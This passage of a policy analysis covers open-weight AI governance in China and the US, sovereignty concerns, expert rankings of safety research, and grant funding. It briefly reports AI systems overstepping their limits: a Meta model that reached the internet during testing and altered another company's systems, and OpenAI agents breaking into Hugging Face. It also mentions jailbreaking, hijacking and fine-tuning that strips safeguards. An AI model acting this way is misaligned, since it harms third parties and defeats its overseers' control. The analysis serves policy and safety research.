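Beijing has practical reasons to allow open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes its support for them as a response to a shortage of computing power. Open models partly make up for the shortage and give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. Leading Chinese founders say the shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Tests of published models show a gap of months, and founders who want more computing power have a reason to stress the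 shortage.

The Chinese government also worries about the strongest models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recounts a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. FDD attributes the talks to concern about hacking and compares them with the American controls on Anthropic a month earlier.

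Cheung and Wang see a tiered policy emerging in China, under which companies could release basic abilities freely, frontier abilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. The tiers resemble those in the Centre for Future Generations' European proposal, but under that proposal vetted researchers anywhere might still be able to use a model too dangerous to publish, while access to China's top tier would depend on the user's country.

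In October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. It said one aim was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption would protect people who have already built on Qwen or DeepSeek. The next Kimi would presumably still need a licence, even if a simplified one, because a new model is not public until its developer releases it.

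Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). On October 22 a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing wants to oversee the transfer of the technology abroad and its installation on foreign servers, but foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without restriction, even if the model is on the list.

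A safety researcher might make the same distinction, since a company can monitor the users of its API and ban them. But the arrangement also steers foreign customers toward access that a Chinese company or government could cut off. The available evidence does not show how much each motive matters. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow but is not doing so. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the proposal, so the supply of leading models had not stopped.

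### A safe harbor in exchange for open releases

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) urges Washington to make safer open-weight models a national priority and warns that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a way to get American companies to release such models.

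Gupta, Fuller and Speer blame the popularity of Chinese models partly on unpredictable American releases, since a business can't plan around a model that may never have a successor. The leading American developers do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. They want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese distillation and theft. Under Gupta, Fuller and Speer's proposal, companies that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

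This safe harbor protects cooperation between companies in exchange for open releases, whereas some participants in the American workshop wanted one that would protect open developers from liability. A company could publish an older model whose abilities were already widely available, which is sensible for safety because the marginal risk would be lower than for a frontier model.

The trade depends on an evaluator that can reject models. A company with a deadline has a reason to press for approval, and a government that wanted American models to displace Chinese ones would have a reason to grant it. If evaluators rejected several models in a row, the schedule would no longer make releases predictable, which was its purpose. Congress would also have to define "capable", or a developer could meet its obligation with a small model that few people want.

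The proposal's security case cites CAISI's tests, which found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. This finding is a good reason for businesses to build products on more robust models, but it is a weaker argument about deliberate misuse, because attackers can retrain American open-weight models too.

### Putting open weights into federal review

MacCarthy is concerned with how dangerous a model is rather than with the supply of models. He attributes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the federal review partly to a successful campaign, led by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies, against a ban on Chinese models. He agrees that a blanket ban would be a terrible idea, but he does not think this justifies exempting open models from a safety review.

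His best example involves two Meta models. During a security test, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under an exemption for open weights, the second model would not get the scrutiny given to the first, even though Meta could never withdraw the weights once they were published.

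MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail the review. The usual objection is that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. He replies that users need somewhere to download a model and somewhere to run it, and that both Hugging Face and the large cloud companies are subject to American law. He adds that governments ban guns and child abuse images without expecting perfect compliance.

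Khawam likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting is a better chokepoint for some models than others. Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro without renting machines, so rules for cloud companies would make misusing it considerably harder. But a model that fits on one graphics card can run without a cloud company. As small models gain the abilities of today's large ones, these rules will stop limiting the misuse of those abilities.

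Foreign hosts would remain out of reach, so MacCarthy wants cooperation with China on a few shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed. That would give Chinese developers a reason to take part, but it would also give the U.S. government a way to exclude them for commercial reasons. Published criteria that apply equally to American models would make such abuse easier to spot.

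### Countries that rely on foreign models

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what China's draft controls, a possible turn away from the country's long embrace of open-weight models, mean for AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes sovereignty as control over how a country builds, deploys and governs AI, and finds that more countries are seeking it.

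Many of them use Chinese weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. US export controls made these models look more attractive. According to Lawfare's July article, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive against Anthropic and promoted it as usable across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

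If Beijing stopped all new releases, Rio could keep running the model it has, whereas Anthropic's customers lost theirs at once in June. Weights cannot be recalled once they are released, which makes a dangerous release hard to correct but is what a government wants if it fears losing access. Rio would not get the next version, though, so its model would gradually fall behind, and the city would have to find another supplier or pay for improvements itself.

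Lawfare published a more sceptical view in September, comparing Chinese AI abroad with China's earlier exports of telecommunications equipment. Officials in Malaysia describe open-weight models as "something you can control", but according to the article, the weights are a nearly free entry point. They can't be used without chips, data centres and other components that cost far more, which China is also willing to supply.

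The comparison is persuasive for a country that buys the whole package, but less so for one that runs Qwen on its own machines, because that country can replace Qwen with Mistral's or Amazon's model without rebuilding the data centre. Switching is then harder the more work people have put into adapting the old model. A health ministry could measure this by copying a chatbot that answers patients in a local language, replacing the model in the copy and recording how long its staff take to restore the same quality. China's export policy is a nuisance if that takes two weeks, but if it takes two years, the ministry needs a second supplier before it loses access to the first.

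### Why governments start with different questions

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed before the NTIA report that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people focus on the benefits or risks in whichever field they already care about. Governments do the same, and their main concern affects which evidence they collect.

| Main concern | First question | Evidence that would help |
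|---|---|---|
| Security | What could an attacker do with these weights? | Tests of retrained models and records of attacks |
| Competition | Whose models will businesses build on? | Prices, usage and the timing of releases |
| Sovereignty | Who could cut off access or stop improvements? | A list of the models that public services use, and the cost of replacing them |

The priority of these concerns can also change with the market. When CSET wrote, most of the open AI ecosystem was in the United States and allied territory, so American officials would naturally ask whether publishing weights helped China. By 2026 they had to ask whether American businesses depended on Chinese weights. Tests of hacking ability, which help with the first question, are of little use for the second.

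Each government also has more than one concern. The Commerce Department put security first when it restricted Anthropic's models, while the Action Plan and the Manhattan Institute's trade are mainly about competition. Beijing's support for open weights serves competition, but its proposed licences also serve security and give it leverage over foreign users. A Chinese security review that delayed the next Kimi by three months might give American defenders more time to repair software, but it would also give the government of Rio a reason to look for another supplier.

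## Surveys and research funding as evidence of priorities

Most research agendas for open-weight models do not rank their questions. Researchers can survey experts to get a ranking, and grant programmes show which questions funders will pay to have studied. Both kinds of evidence exist for AI safety in general, but little of it is specifically about open weights.

### An expert survey of 105 research areas

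The most explicit ranking comes from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to score 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance*.) The team invited 515 people, mainly people who had published in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

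Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of at most 25, and left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either statement.

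Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, and tests of hacking ability fifth. Such tests matter for any decision to publish weights, but no area on the list was specifically about open-weight models. These come closest:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
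|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fine-tuning changes a model | 4.00 | 3.75 | 15.00 | 28 |
| Auditing and filtering training data | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 38 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 52 |
| Limiting a model's ability to do harmful tasks | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.08 | 62 |
| Targeted changes to a model, including unlearning | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 67 |

Filtering ranks well above unlearning, which fits the later experiments, but only four or five people rated each of these areas. A one-point change in one of the four ratings of filtering's importance would have moved it up to a tie for 30th place or down to 43rd, so the differences between neighbouring ranks mean very little. "Limiting a model's ability to do harmful tasks" was also among the areas on which respondents disagreed most.

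The list of options matters as much as the scores. Respondents could not rate staged release or tamper-resistant training because neither was listed, and "tamper-proofing", which ranked 48th, meant physical seals on hardware. Watermarking was in an area that received too few ratings to be ranked. The only area whose description mentioned open source, on preventing the concentration of power in AI, also received too few ratings, so one of the main arguments for open models has no score. The threshold for severe harm also disadvantages research on non-consensual sexual images, although Kapoor and colleagues had found a considerable marginal risk from such images.

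All but one respondent rated at least one area as both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a strong signal for funders. But one would expect the same result if respondents were rating their own fields, and this is hard to check because their answers were anonymous.

Timing can also affect survey answers. DeepSeek released R1 while the survey was open, and the *Deep Ignorance* results came out after it closed. A newer survey had a similar problem because it opened on April 30, 2026, just after Claude Mythos appeared, and closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

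### What multiplying does to a ranking

The survey also covers access control, which means securing the interfaces through which people and programs reach a model's weights. Access control matters most to companies that want to keep their weights secret, while data filtering is especially useful to companies that publish them.

On importance alone, access control scored 4.75 and tied for third place, while filtering scored 4.00 and tied for 30th. Including tractability reverses their order:

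- access control: 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06, which puts it 44th
- data filtering: 4.00 × 3.50 = 14.00, which puts it 38th

If the team had added the two ratings instead of multiplying them, both areas would have scored 7.5, so which area ranks higher depends on the formula. Multiplying also treats "agree" (4) as exactly twice "disagree" (2), which an agreement scale does not justify.

Funders still have good reason to consider tractability, since a small grant for an important problem may achieve nothing if progress needs far more money. But the survey measured tractability for a budget of $10 million over two years, so a government prepared to spend fifty times as much should give more weight to the importance ratings. For such funders, O'Brien and colleagues list the areas with the largest gaps between the two ratings, with access control first.

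The security company Irregular found a similar split in a general AI security agenda it wrote with RAND and others, with input from more than 20 experts. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response. The most important priorities tended to need large partnerships with government or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out. The same distinction probably applies to open weights. For example, a common benchmark for tamper resistance would be fairly cheap, but testing data filtering on a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be expensive.

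### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) relied on discussion instead of scores. A committee of eight drafted a synthesis of existing research plans, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore in April 2025. After several rounds of comments, the final text kept to points of broad agreement. One of its sources was a 2024 overview of safety problems in language models by Anwar and colleagues, which also supplied much of the survey's list of areas, so the consensus and the survey are not fully independent.

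The 2025 consensus dealt with open-weight models mainly in two paragraphs, one on tampering and one on tracing models. On tampering, it noted that a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning could often undo the best protections. It suggested changing how developers pretrain models, or teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous topics. *Deep Ignorance* tested both approaches, and only changing pretraining worked.

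A year later, open-weight models had become far more prominent. Participants from 13 countries met in May, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names safety for these models as one of three critical priorities, alongside growing misuse and AI systems that resist oversight. Open-weight models now have their own subsection on curating training data, unlearning that withstands tampering, and testing models under realistic misuse. Because prevention is so difficult, the consensus also calls research on society's resilience essential. For child abuse images, it considers the science comparatively mature and says the main needs are common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that are hard to remove.

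The change partly reflects events. The 2026 text warns that some developers were about to release open-weight models roughly as capable as the closed models whose makers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The choice of writers may also have contributed, since two of the three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Oskar Galeev, had co-written earlier agendas on open-weight models. But Casper had also helped coordinate the writing in 2025, so the choice of writers can't fully explain the change.

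The range of contributors also widened to include people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, although neither year's list shows an affiliation with Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. The 2026 consensus reports a high level of agreement on priorities but states that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. Most contributors could therefore accept the label "critical", but it does not show how they would divide a budget.

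In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked other experts to rate 24 risks rather than research. Even with pragmatic precautions, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% both for weapons and cyberattacks and for the centralisation of power. Publishing weights could increase the first risk and reduce the second, so a funder can't derive a position on open release from these ratings.

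### Grants for making open models safer

Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models, runs the grant programme most directly concerned with open-weight safety. In August 2026, the company offered up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). Proposals were due on September 25 (*Safety Research Grants*).

Many of the suggested topics also appear in Casper and colleagues' agenda, including classifiers for hazardous data, tamper-resistant training and estimates of worst-case risk. Another suggested topic is whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive hacking skills much more than its offensive ones. Researchers would train a model for defence, measure how much both sets of skills improved, and check whether the difference survived an attacker's attempts to remove it. Thinking Machines also wants to know whether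 small, cheap experiments can predict how quickly safeguards fail when an attacker spends more.

Each grant is worth at most $50,000, or 0.5% of the $10 million in the survey's question. Credits for a fine-tuning service are best suited to work on models that have already been trained, so research on pretraining needs a different kind of support. By the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens), each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 16,000 hours. At $2.50 an hour, training one model would cost roughly $40,000, and the experiment compared several.

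The US National Science Foundation gave Indiana University $1.18 million to look for vulnerabilities in open models that scientists use, according to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. The research should protect people who use the models, but it won't necessarily prevent misuse.

In June, the Department of State issued *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026), a call for safeguards against misuse as chemical and biological AI models spread. Grantable (2026) lists the amount as $4 million. The call covers specialised scientific models, which can be much smaller than general-purpose language models.

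Another grant could help with measuring biological risk. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a project on how well benchmark scores track what AI can do in a real laboratory. The tests of gpt-oss and the *Deep Ignorance* models relied heavily on written questions, so the project's findings would affect how reassuring a low score is.

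CSET's earlier *FRG Call for Research Ideas Expanding the Toolkit for Frontier Model Releases* invited ideas on staged release that went beyond the choice between open and closed.

### Larger budgets with broader aims

Several general AI safety programmes are much larger. In March 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that the Alignment Project's first grants average £450,000. AISI created the fund, and Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the fund $7.5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, supported by leading AI companies and philanthropists, has had over $10 million since 2023.

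The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences offers grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another (Cummings, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Opens $1M+ Grants for Trustworthy AI Research*). The programme's first aim is to understand and forecast misalignment, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Open Philanthropy, another large funder, planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Its *Request for Proposals* begins with adversarial machine learning and sophisticated misbehaviour in language models.

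Some, but not all, of this funding should be counted as money for open-weight safety. A better way to make models resist attacks may help with both open and closed models. Estimating the share that helps with open weights would require reading the funded proposals and checking whether each method still works after a third party has changed the weights.

Funding for open safety tools should be counted separately, because ROOST's funding, for example, pays for software that platforms can use whether their models are open or closed. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* also mentions a National Science Foundation programme for secure open-source software, which can support tools and evaluation suites.

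Funding the development of fully open models does not by itself make them harder to misuse. A government could double its spending on open models without funding any work on tamper resistance.

Grant announcements also leave out what companies spend internally. OpenAI paid its own staff to retrain gpt-oss, and Moonshot paid to train a second version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small public programme may therefore mean that funders think a problem is unimportant, or that they expect companies to pay for it. That expectation would be risky, because companies have weak incentives to develop these safeguards. Funders could check it if developers reported how much staff time and computing they had used on safeguards and testing for each release.
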